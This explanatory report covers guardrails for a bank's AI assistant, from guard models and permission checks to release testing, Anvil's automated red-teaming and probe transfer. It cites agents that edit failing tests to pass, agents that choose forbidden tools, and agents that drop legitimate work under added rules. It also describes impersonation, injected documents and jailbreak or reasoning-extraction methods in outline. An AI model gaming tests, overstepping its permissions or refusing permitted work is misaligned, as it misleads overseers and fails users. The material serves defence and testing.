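Some guard models receive the policy as text along with the content they judge. Developers can then change the policy by editing the text, whereas a trained classifier must be retrained (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*). *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduced guard models for user-written policies that can either answer quickly or reason first. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) lists Mistral's Shieldstral as another model trained to apply a supplied policy.

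Applying several policies at once is still difficult. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) counts an answer as correct only if the model labels the text correctly under every policy supplied. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did this 46.3% of the time, slightly more often than the much larger GPT-5 Thinking (43.2%). OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better.

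*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on records of agents' behaviour, where one policy may allow an action that another forbids. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on the paper's own test and on DynaBench, which Hoover and colleagues built. About half the cases in each test are violations.

| Guard model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5 | 76.8 |
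| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| TypeSafe Jev | 82.4 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (fixed categories) | 58.9 | 51.9 |

The guard with fixed categories did little better than guessing. AdaGuard beat DynaGuard on the test AdaGuard's creators built and lost to it on the other, so the bank should test any guard on the bank's own policy. On the AdaGuard test, AdaGuard-8B listed exactly the right broken rules in 77.1% of cases, and it did about as well with policies of 51 to 100 rules. The list helps an analyst find the rule behind a false alarm.

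A guard may reach its verdict without using the policy. *LPG* (2026) removed from the policy only the rule that each unsafe example had broken, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B gave that verdict in 36% of cases. The general model Qwen3-4B gave it in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. An engineer who deletes a bad rule should therefore check that the guard has stopped enforcing it.

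### Permission checks and system prompts

A permission check is ordinary code that runs between the assistant and its tools. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares such a check with an instruction in the system prompt. Each of its 200 tasks gave an agent a reason to use a tool outside its role. In one, a user claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to issue a refund. The table shows how often, in percent, each model chose a forbidden tool.

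| Model | No rule | Allowed tools listed in the prompt | Permission check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5 | 37.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5 | 11.5 | 0 |

The check hides forbidden tools from the model and examines each call again before running it, in case the model names a hidden tool, so the zeros follow from the design. The other figures are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because Uppala required the models to choose a tool for every task. The prompt rule still leaves the decision to the model that the attacker is trying to persuade.

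The bank's assistant needs the balance lookup for honest customers, so hiding tools would not stop it from disclosing balances. The check also has to examine the values in the call. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a system that allows certain values only if trusted context supports them. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents, the system cut the attack success rate from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to 0% with GPT-5.4. Some of the remaining attacks were meant to make the agent write something, which a check on tools cannot stop. Others used values that the policy did not cover or labeled incorrectly.

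### The bank example: 12 leaked balances

Suppose the bank's red team runs 400 tests in which a user logs in as one customer and tries to learn another's balance. The assistant discloses the balance in 12 of them, or 3%. The analyst groups the 12 by wording. The user claims to be a relative of the account holder in seven and to work for the bank in three. In the other two, the request is in an uploaded letter.

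The three apparent problems have a single cause, which is visible in the tool logs. In all 12 tests, the assistant sent the balance lookup an account number that did not belong to the logged-in customer, and the lookup returned the balance because it accepts any account number. The analyst searches the other 388 logs for the same mismatch and finds 29 more cases where the assistant retrieved the balance but did not reveal it. The lookup had therefore released private data in 41 tests, or about 10%, and the leak rate was 3% only because the model withheld the balance in those 29 cases.

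The engineers consider three fixes:

- A pattern filter blocks chat messages that contain the word "balance" and mention a relative or bank staff.
- A written policy tells a guard model to block requests for information about anyone else's account. The guard reads uploaded documents as well as messages.
- A permission check in the lookup compares the account with the customer's login.

The permission check needs only one condition:

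allow the lookup only if the logged-in customer is on the account's list of authorised people

They test each fix on the 12 original attacks, 24 rewordings and 100 honest questions about shared accounts. The results are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Fix | Original attacks stopped, of 12 | Rewordings stopped, of 24 | Honest questions blocked, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | 10 | 4 | 15 |
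| Written policy | 12 | 21 | 3 |
| Permission check | 12 | 24 | 0 |

The pattern filter removes only the tested wording. It misses the two letters because it does not read uploads, and it misses a user who asks how much money a relative "has". It also blocks a customer who asks whether a spouse can see the balance of a joint account.

The written policy covers the meaning of the request, so it stops most rewordings. But if the user types only an account number, the guard cannot determine who owns the account. The policy performs as well as the permission check on the 12 original attacks, so a team that reran only those might wrongly choose the policy.

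The permission check removes the cause of the leaks because it takes the customer's identity from the login, which nothing in the chat can change. It would also have stopped the 29 lookups that leaked nothing. Joint account holders still get an answer because their names are on the list. The bank should put the check in the service that stores the balances, since another tool, such as a statement search, might have the same flaw. The check does not help if someone has stolen a customer's login.

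If a language model writes the check, it may leave out the ownership condition and turn "customers may view their own accounts" into "customers may view accounts". *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes an automatic test for this mistake. If the policy contains a phrase such as "their own records" and the generated code has no ownership condition, the system sends the code back for repair.

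### Generating rules from failures

Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming software, sells a product that writes policies from test results. Promptfoo's *Adaptive Guardrails* gives this procedure:

1. A red-team run attacks one application and records the failures.
2. A language model writes policies from the failures and the application's context. Each prompt to this model contains five sampled attacks. With more than 20 attacks, the software works in batches of 25 and then combines the results.
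3. The software merges policies that overlap.
4. The user tests the policies, edits them and adds others by hand.
5. In use, pattern filters run first. If none matches, a model reads the policies and gives the text a severity score from 0 to 1. The user's thresholds determine whether the system blocks the text or issues a warning.
6. After a new scan, the user regenerates the guardrail. This replaces the automatic policies and keeps the manual ones.

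For the bank's 12 failures, this process would produce policies for messages and replies but not the permission check, because Promptfoo does not generate rules for tool calls from scans. The bank would have to find the cause in its logs and add that check by hand. Promptfoo acknowledges that its guardrails block only attacks similar to those already found. An earlier version of Promptfoo's *Adaptive Guardrails* calls false positives minimal but gives no rate. There appear to be no independent measurements of the product.

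In *Lattice*, Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini use 100 labelled conversations to write and revise rules for flagging harmful ones. If the rules miss a harmful conversation, the system broadens an existing rule or adds one, and if they flag a harmless conversation, it tightens the rule responsible. It also deletes unused rules and merges similar ones. It keeps a change only if the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful conversations caught, does not fall.

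The system reduced 23 rules to six, and its F1 score on the training conversations rose from 82% to 93%. The table shows results on 652 new conversations, half of them harmful. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Guardrail | Precision (%) | Harmful conversations caught (%) | Harmless conversations flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 95 | 32 | 1.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 98 | 50 | 1.0 |
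| NeMo Guardrails | 82 | 93 | 20 |
| Lattice | 90 | 93 | 10 |

Lattice has the highest F1 score but flags about one harmless conversation in ten. That would be far too many for the bank, which should apply its limit on false positives to every edit, even one that raises the F1 score.

*AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) turned 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 rules. Each rule states when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, what to do instead and at which stage. For example, an agent fixing a bug must not change a failing test to make it pass, unless the user asked for a corrected test. The agent loads only the rules relevant to its current task.

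The researchers then ran Claude Code on 100 new tasks, each with one step designed to cause trouble, three times with the rules and three times without. With the rules, runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and fully successful runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. But runs in which the agent abandoned legitimate work rose from zero to 19.3%. The reviewers could tell which runs used the rules, which may have influenced their judgments. The rules are instructions in the agent's context and do not block any action, so they have the same basic weakness as Uppala's prompt rule.

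*AIR* (2026) also has the agent write a rule after an incident, but it can enforce the rule. It checks later plans against the rule and blocks a matching action before any tool runs.

### Narrow, broad and conflicting rules

A ban lets reworded attacks through if it is too narrow and blocks honest users if it is too broad. A list of what is allowed blocks honest users if it is too narrow and lets attacks through if it is too broad. *AGENTCAP* compares its approach with Progent, whose generated policies often allow only the values a task is expected to need. Progent blocked legitimate calls that used other values, and agents completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks under it, compared with 78.4% under AGENTCAP.

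A permission that is too broad can let an attack through. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the system reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to 0% with one model and from 44.1% to 0% with another. Some injected payments still went to payees the user already knew, but the benchmark did not count these as successful attacks. In another set of tasks, a malicious calendar event got through because the generated check was weaker than the written clause.

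Engineers can avoid some gaps by blocking everything that no rule allows, but this also blocks more legitimate work. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports that 13% of the calls its system stopped on one benchmark used tools whose effects the system could not model, such as general shell commands. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, measured the trade-off in 225 runs with five sets of rules. Moving from the loosest set to the strictest raised the share of violations prevented from 0% to 68.1%, but lowered the task success rate from 35.6% to 6.7%.

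Merging rules involves a similar choice, between many narrow rules and one general one. If the bank has 40 narrow rules and each wrongly blocks a different 0.1% of messages, together they block 4%. One general rule is easier to maintain but may block harmless messages that none of the 40 would. In an example on Promptfoo's earlier page, three rules about role-play become one rule against adopting another persona to get around safety guidelines. Without that last condition, the merged rule would also block harmless role-play. Dai and Wang merge a specific rule into a general one only if the general rule restricts no additional legitimate behaviour.

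Rules can also conflict. One bank rule might forbid discussing another person's account, while another tells the assistant to help customers who hold a power of attorney. A guard model that reads both may apply either one. Dai and Wang's method would keep both rules but state more precisely when each applies. The bank could add an exception for people on the account's authorised list and use the permission check to determine who qualifies.

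Automatic systems may also react to too little evidence. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that add guards against failures that never happened. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) tells its updating agent not to change the guard policy because of a single miss or false alarm. A single confirmed leak should still be enough for the bank to fix the lookup, because it can see the cause in the logs. *PolicyGuard* (2026) proposes editing the policy against one set of examples until it stops improving, then freezing it and testing it once on hidden data.

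### Cost and delay

Permission checks add very little delay. On a single machine, Uppala's took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to list the allowed tools, although network traffic would add to that. Pattern filters also run without calling a model.

Guard models take longer. *Jev-Guard* (2026) first selects the relevant part of a policy and then judges the action, which takes an average of 240 milliseconds. Promptfoo's earlier page gives 200 to 500 milliseconds per check. *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, a small experiment on zihaoliu's personal blog, found that NeMo Guardrails added a median of 443 milliseconds, or 6.8%, a difference that could have been due to chance. These figures come from different systems and workloads, so they give only a rough idea of the delay.

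The number of calls also affects the cost. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had to call Shieldstral ten times per post, once for each type of harm. At that rate, 100,000 messages a day at the bank would require a million guard calls. To reduce costs, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its internal policy-reading model reads. It sometimes lets the reply go ahead while the slower model is checking.

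Promptfoo allows the guard and the assistant to run at the same time, but recommends holding back the reply until the guard has finished. Running them together saves time, although the bank still pays for replies that the guard blocks. It is unsafe if the assistant can use tools during the check, because the assistant might send a payment before the check is finished.

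## Testing a guardrail before release

The bank's engineers built their guardrail from attacks the red team had already found, so they should expect it to block those attacks. A program that stored the text of the 12 balance leaks and blocked exact copies would score 12 out of 12, but it would not stop anyone who changed a word. A perfect score means little even for a better guardrail, because the engineers would have kept revising it until it passed. Even if the 12 attacks had been new and the guardrail had blocked them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

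A release test therefore needs attacks that had no influence on the guardrail, as well as ordinary requests that the guardrail should let through.

| Test | What the testers send | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Stored attacks, unchanged | Old failures have not returned |
| Held-out types | Kinds of attack that the engineers kept out of the training data | The guardrail may stop attacks that nobody has listed |
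| Adaptive attack | Attacks revised after each reply and sent to the complete system | An attacker of that skill needs more attempts than the test allowed |
| Legitimate traffic | Ordinary requests | The guardrail rarely blocks honest users |

### Replay and held-out attack types

Replaying saved attacks takes little compute, and it tests every version of the guardrail on the same set. If version 4 misses an attack that version 3 blocked, the engineers know that a change has undone an old fix.

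Stored conversations are harder to replay than single messages. In a five-message attack, the later messages respond to what the old assistant wrote. If the new assistant replies differently to the first message, the second may no longer make sense, and the attack can fail for that reason alone. Testers can avoid this by storing the attack's goal and tactic and having an attacker model write new messages.

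Replay can also make a system look much safer than it is. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), an earlier version of Franco's study, found that the two models stopped nearly all attacks that used a fixed disguise. Attacks that adapted to the models' replies caused most of the remaining failures. A release test that only replayed stored disguises would have missed most of the failures.

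The bank's attacks fall into three groups, so to test held-out types, its engineers can train three trial classifiers, each without one group. These results are invented:

| Attack type | Caught when in the training data (%) | Caught when left out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| User poses as bank staff | 96 | 88 |
| Instructions hidden in a document | 94 | 41 |
| Request spread over several messages | 92 | 63 |

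The bank will train the released classifier on all three groups, so the middle column better predicts how it will handle them. The last column suggests how it might handle a fourth type that nobody at the bank has thought of. That estimate is very rough because there are only three groups, and the figure for a new type could be anywhere from 41% to 88% or outside that range.

A held-out set stops being a fair test once the engineers use it to choose between versions. Suppose they test 20 versions on the same 100 held-out attacks, and every version has a true catch rate of 80%. If the versions' errors are independent, the best one will score about 87% by luck. The bank should keep a sealed set and use it once, after choosing the final version, as Skye and Eam did with half of their questions.

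### Adaptive attacks on the complete system

In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the system responds and revises the attack. Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that such attacks beat many published defences. An automated attack by the UK AI Security Institute also succeeded against deployed classifiers.

Testers should attack the whole system the bank plans to release: the assistant, the classifier, the rules, the permission checks and the software that connects them. A classifier may catch an instruction on page 40 of a document when testers send it that page directly, but it will miss the instruction after release if the bank's software gives it only the first 20 pages while the assistant reads the whole file.

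An attacker's chance of getting past a guardrail rises with the number of attempts, so testers have to decide how many to allow. If a guardrail catches 95% of independent attempts, an attacker who makes 20 has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A test report should therefore give the success rate at several limits, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts.

Testers also have to decide what the attacker can see. A real customer usually sees only a reply or a refusal. An attacker that can also see the classifier's score finds weaknesses faster, which makes the test harsher, but an outsider would take longer to succeed than the attacker did in the test.

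Testers should also run the same attacks without the guardrail. If an attacker needs 500 requests with it and 400 without it, most of the resistance comes from the assistant's own training. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving American and British government testers several configurations, including completely unprotected models. The testers could also attack prototype safeguards before release, when the company could still change them.

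### Legitimate traffic and the base rate

Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a guardrail with a small false-positive rate can block far more legitimate requests than attacks. Suppose 20 of a million requests are attacks, and the guardrail catches 95% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.05%. It blocks 19 attacks and about 500 legitimate requests (0.0005 × 999,980), so about 3.7% of its blocks (19 of 519) are correct.

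The general formula for the share of correct blocks, or precision, is:

precision = s·a / (s·a + f·(1 − a))

When one request in 50,000 is an attack, catching every attack would raise the guardrail's precision, the share of blocked requests that are attacks, only from 3.7% to 3.8%. Halving its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests it blocks, would raise precision from 3.7% to 7.1%. For half of its blocks to be correct, the guardrail could block only about 0.0019% of legitimate requests, or one in 53,000.

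As with the bank's judge, a test set with equal numbers of attacks and legitimate requests would hide this problem, because precision would look close to 100%.

The bank can measure the false-positive rate in a shadow deployment, but it needs a large sample. Five wrongful blocks in 10,000 requests give a rate of 0.05%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.12%. With 50 in 100,000 requests, the interval narrows to between 0.04% and 0.07%.

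Staff can read all 519 blocked requests and decide which were legitimate, but they cannot realistically find the one missed attack among the more than 999,000 requests that passed. They should therefore measure the false-positive rate on real traffic, but they have to measure the catch rate with red-team tests.

The block rate for honest questions about fraud again needs to be measured separately, because a fraud victim is probably the customer the bank least wants to turn away. If these questions make up 2% of traffic and account for 400 of the 500 blocks, the guardrail blocks 2% of them and about 0.01% of everything else.

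### A release rule

A guardrail with low precision can still be worth using if an attack does much more harm than a wrongful block. In the example, 19 attacks would have to do more damage than 500 wrongful blocks, so the average attack must do more than 26 times as much damage as a wrongful block. If a wrongful block costs the bank $5 in staff time and lost goodwill, the average attack must cost it more than about $130.

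The same calculation can help choose a threshold. Suppose a stricter setting catches 99% of attacks but wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate requests. Per million requests, it stops 0.8 more attacks on average and blocks about 4,500 more legitimate requests. The stricter setting is worthwhile only if an attack costs more than about 5,600 times as much as a wrongful block, or about $28,000 if each block costs $5. The bank would probably reject it if a typical attack reveals one account balance. A company that fears its model could help someone build a biological weapon might accept it.

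Estimates of rare, severe harm are mostly guesswork, so the risk manager should also set limits that no saving elsewhere can offset. The bank might release the guardrail only if:

- it blocks every stored attack that the current version blocks;
- it catches at least 80% of each held-out type, not just 80% on average;
- an adaptive attacker with 1,000 requests never gets an unauthorised transfer;
- it blocks no more than 0.05% of ordinary requests and 0.5% of honest questions about fraud.

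By this rule, the classifier in the earlier table would fail on two of the three held-out types. The engineers would have to find more varied training attacks or add another defence.

The bank also has to define what counts as a serious failure. Jailbreaks range from causing minor misbehaviour to giving broad access to harmful help, and Anthropic says there is no agreed framework for describing their severity. The risk manager should write the definition before the test, because a team with a release date may be tempted to call an awkward result minor.

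### Anvil

Developers may have only hours or days to test a guardrail this thoroughly before a release, while attackers can search for weaknesses for months afterward. Anthropic had relied on contractors and on bounties, which pay outsiders for jailbreaks, but both became less productive as its safeguards improved. In one bounty for its biological classifiers, testers spent more than seven weeks and 430 hours. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

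In November 2026, Anthropic announced Anvil, an automated red-teaming system built on Claude. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西) reports its main results in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Anvil starts many independent Claude sessions in parallel, each attacking the target model and its classifiers. Researchers can suggest broad initial strategies, such as using another language. Each session then revises its requests in response to the target's replies.

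Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, compared with 75 for Anthropic's previous system on a similar budget. The previous system could return to an earlier point in a conversation but had no tool for probing a classifier's scores. Anvil also generally does better when a more capable Claude model runs it.

Outsiders would find it hard to build the same system on the public version of Claude. When Anthropic left the attacker model's own safeguards on, they blocked 97% of the red-team sessions, 85% of them at the first request. That protection would not stop an attacker who used an open-weight model instead.

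### Anvil compared with human testers

In February 2026, Anthropic set a public goal of building an internal method by January 1, 2027 that could match or exceed all its bounty participants combined at finding jailbreaks (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). The goal focused on classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed and planned to judge the result by whether its own findings were more substantial in aggregate than those from the bounties.

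Anthropic marked the goal as complete on October 6. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the comparison used bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11, with eight questions and three generations of biological classifiers. For each of the 24 pairings of question and classifier, Anthropic compared Anvil's most serious jailbreak with the best human submission. Anvil's was more serious in 23 pairings and equally serious in one. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties took weeks to months.

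Anthropic also compared Anvil with outside experts in two other areas, as 智东西 reports:

| Test | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| 24 pairings of cybersecurity task and model | Tried 22 and reported 11 successes | Succeeded in all 24, with a first success in 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
| Requests before the first substantial leak of hidden reasoning | About 102,200 | 435 |

Nine of the 11 human successes in cybersecurity used a second model with weak safeguards or none to write or run some of the code. Anthropic did not count these, because its definition requires the protected model to carry out every step. That definition is sensible for testing one model's safeguards, but a real attacker can use several models, so the strict count of two may understate the practical risk.

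In the hidden-reasoning test, Anvil needed about 1/235 as many requests as the experts to reach its first success. A single first success depends heavily on luck, so the wider results are better evidence. The experts found their first substantial leak after about 102,200 requests. After the same number, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. In total, the experts sent about 2.04 million requests and Anvil sent about 132,000. Anvil was more efficient and had broader coverage, but the most serious leaks on each side were similarly severe.

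Anvil missed some types of attack that people found. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of the biological attacks into 54 types of strategy. Anvil and the human testers both found 30 of these, the testers alone found 18, and Anvil alone found six. Anvil scored higher on average in 21 of the 30 shared types. Its six unique types had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the testers' 18. The human-only types thus tended to score lower, but they made up a third of the total, and a company that stopped using human testers could miss them.

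The results do not show that Anvil is better than people at red-teaming in general. Anthropic built both Anvil and the classifiers it attacked, set the goal, and judged whether Anvil had met it. Anvil may have had advantages that the human testers lacked, such as access to classifier scores and a set of starting strategies. The elapsed times do not show how much work each side did, because Anvil's sessions run in parallel. But Anthropic found that Anvil's biological jailbreaks were more severe on average for the same number of requests.

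The 24 biological pairings also come from only eight questions, so they are not 24 independent contests. Even so, 23 wins and a tie are unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that the result would hold for people with different skills or incentives, such as a state's intelligence service. Anthropic set the goal partly to prepare for such attackers, and bounty participants may not represent them.

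Anvil also did well at finding universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden questions with little change. Anthropic compared three from Anvil with the two best human candidates from its latest biological bounty, and Anvil's were more severe on average and in the worst case. In cybersecurity, two outside teams had not found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 after more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests.

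### Using Anvil to improve a guardrail

Anthropic then used Anvil to improve the classifiers that stop users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning, which it produces before its visible answer. Researchers wrote tasks in mathematics, science and programming and scored how completely each reply revealed the reasoning. They counted a leak as substantial if its score passed a set threshold.

A full search with Anvil took about a day, which limited how many versions of the classifier the researchers could compare. So they built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Anvil starts from that strategy and adapts it to the classifier under test. This shorter test took three hours and ranked the classifiers in the same order as the full search.

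The researchers checked the classifiers with stored attacks, with adaptive attacks and against real use of Anthropic's programming interface:

| Measure | Model | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks missed | – | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests needed for half of Anvil's sessions to succeed | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests needed for half of Anvil's sessions to succeed | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
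| Extraction success in real traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Extraction success in real traffic | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

All three measures improved, but by very different amounts. The share of stored attacks that the classifiers missed fell by a factor of 79, while an adaptive attacker needed only 3 to 3.5 times as many requests. On Opus 5, attack success in real traffic fell by a factor of 2.3. The rows cover different models, so the factors are not strictly comparable, but a team that tested only on stored attacks would have thought the problem was almost solved.

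The traffic figures are valuable because the people who sent the requests had no part in designing the tests. They do not show how much of the improvement came from Anvil, since Anthropic changed other defences in the same period. Skilled attackers may also have moved to other models or given up. The 0% for Fable 5.1 would also be weak evidence if it came from only a few attempts.

The library's strategies worked against earlier classifiers, and the researchers used the library to compare new ones, so a classifier could improve on those 79 sessions without improving much against a new strategy. The shorter test suits daily development, but a release decision should still include a full search.

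### What developers reply

Anvil has succeeded against protected models, but developers argue that a guardrail can be useful even if it doesn't stop every attack, because it makes attacks slower, more expensive and easier to notice.

In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, safeguards raised the cost of an attack by up to 28 times. Most tasks took Anvil between 100 and 1,000 messages without safeguards, and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them. The increase may deter someone acting on impulse, but a well-funded group can afford 10,000 automated messages. The safeguards also failed to stop Anvil on most of these tasks.

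Long attacks give the developer more chances to notice the account behind them. More than 84% of Anvil's cybersecurity sessions included at least five consecutive attempts to find wording that the classifier would accept. The developer could look for such runs of blocked requests and suspend the account. If a guardrail catches 95% of independent attempts, an attacker who loses the account after three blocks has a 14% chance of success (1 − 0.95³), compared with 64% for an attacker who can make 20 attempts.

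If false alarms were independent, the same rule would rarely affect an honest customer. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, about one customer in 50,000 would be blocked three times in 100 messages. But a customer who often asks about fraud may trigger the same false alarm repeatedly, so a person should review the account before the bank suspends it. An attacker can also open new accounts, so the defence needs identity checks too.

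Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes monitoring of this kind. Between December 2025 and August 2026, the company disrupted malicious operations in seven areas, including cyberattacks and fraud, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Under its roadmap, the company aims to have a system by January 1, 2027 that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement. Monitoring can limit an operation that takes weeks, but it may come too late if a single reply does the damage.

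Monitoring can tolerate more false alarms than blocking can. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation after each reply and gives it a priority for human review. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 flags. Blocking all 10,000 conversations would be unacceptable, but reviewers can start with those given the highest priority. The method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

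Both companies also rely on several layers of defence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes combining training the model to behave well with isolated test environments, safeguards that block requests, and monitoring. If one layer misses 5% of attacks and another misses 20%, together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 5% if every attack that beats the first layer also beats the second. False alarms also accumulate when either layer can block a request.

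The bank can check how much a second layer adds by sending it the attacks that got past the first. If the classifier misses 50 of 1,000 attacks and the permission check stops 40 of those, the check adds a lot of protection. If it stops only two, it adds little because it has nearly the same weakness as the classifier.

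## Keeping guardrails effective as the model changes

A release test covers one guardrail around one version of the model. If the bank later tunes its assistant on another year of conversations, or moves to a newer open-weight model, the same guardrail may work less well. Attackers also keep finding new methods, so the guardrail needs updates even when the assistant stays the same.

### What a model update can break

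| Change in the assistant | Effect on the guardrail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses less often | More harmful replies reach the output filter | Researchers have measured the loss of refusals, but the effect on the filter is reasoning |
| Its replies change in style, length or language | The classifier has to judge text unlike its training data | Indirect measurements |
| It gains a tool or a skill | No rule or filter covers the new route | Reasoning |
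| Its activations shift | A probe's scores or threshold no longer fit | Direct measurements |

Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 attacks and refuses 98% of them, and an output filter catches 95% of harmful replies. The filter receives 200 harmful replies and misses 10. If fine-tuning lowers the refusal rate to 60%, the filter receives 4,000 harmful replies and misses 200, even though it still catches 95%. In practice the catch rate could change, because the extra replies come from attacks the assistant refused before fine-tuning, and many of these may be blunt and easy to catch.

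Refusal rates can fall much further than that. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned six open-weight models on 100 harmful examples each, and refusal rates on harmful requests fell from at least 91% to at most 6%. These were deliberate attacks, so ordinary fine-tuning should usually do less damage.

No published study appears to run one unchanged guard on the outputs of successive models. The closest evidence comes from guards tested on different kinds of text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an open-weight guard that scores each token of a reply. Its multilingual version, trained on 17 languages, missed 4.6% of harmful replies in English, 12.0% in Thai and 22.2% in Hindi. If an update led the bank's assistant to answer more customers in Hindi, the guard would probably miss more harmful replies, even if the assistant's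 replies were no more harmful than before.

Changes in the style and length of a model's replies may also affect the guard. Lenin and colleagues used several models to write their training replies so that the guard would not learn one model's style. They trained it only on final answers and warn that a reasoning trace, in which a model considers a harmful request at length before declining, is a different kind of input. Attackers evaded an earlier version of the guard by placing harmful text after a long harmless passage. An assistant that starts writing longer replies might expose the same weakness by accident, though nobody seems to have tested this.

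New tools and skills can leave gaps that retraining the old guardrail would not close. If the bank's new assistant can read photographs of cheques and the input filter checks only typed text, an instruction written on a cheque never reaches the filter. If the engineers add a tool that orders replacement cards, the permission check on the balance lookup does not apply to it. Blocking each new tool until someone has written a rule for it avoids the second problem but causes some delay.

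### Whether probes survive an update

An activation probe relies on the model's internal activations, so an update could make it unreliable while barely changing the assistant's replies. Researchers usually measure how well a probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones with the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

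Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models derived from the same base, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model tuned on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the derived models. On prompts from other sources, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

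The probes still worked although the activations had moved. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If this rotation, by an angle θ, were the only cause of loss, the probes on the reasoning models would have kept a fraction cos θ of the separation between the two classes, or 82% to 86%. They kept 88% to 98%. This may be partly because a linear probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector w, so even large movements at right angles to w don't affect it.

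Lee and colleagues found that probes trained on the original models could still separate harmful from harmless prompts after harmful fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995. The prompts were almost as easy to separate in three base models with no safety training as in their tuned versions. The distinction therefore seems to come largely from pre-training, which may be why fine-tuning does not easily erase it.

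After tuning, a probe's old threshold can fail even if its AUROC is still high. Suppose three harmful prompts score 4, 3 and 2, three harmless ones score −2, −3 and −4, and the threshold is 0. If tuning lowers every score by 5, the harmful prompts still score higher than the harmless ones, so the AUROC remains 1. But the highest score is now −1, so the probe flags nothing. Lee and colleagues saw this problem in practice. In 49 of 72 tests, the old threshold classified at most 60% of prompts correctly.

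False alarms can rise too. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. The AUROC alone would not have shown this increase.

The bank should reset a threshold using labelled attacks as well as harmless traffic, even though harmless traffic is plentiful. When Lee and colleagues used harmless traffic alone, accuracy ranged from 45% to 97% on sets of 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, where flagging every prompt would have scored 67%.

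Transfer can also fail between closely related models. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), probes trained on instruction-tuned models reached an AUROC of only 0.72 on Mistral's base model and 0.70 on Llama's. A bank would rarely move from a tuned model back to its base, so Tsatsos's results are more relevant to an ordinary update.

If the bank switches to an unrelated model, it cannot simply copy the probe, because the two models represent the same text with different numbers. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested a way to convert it. They ran both models on 600 neutral sentences and looked for the rotation R that minimises:

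Σᵢ ‖bᵢ − R·aᵢ‖²

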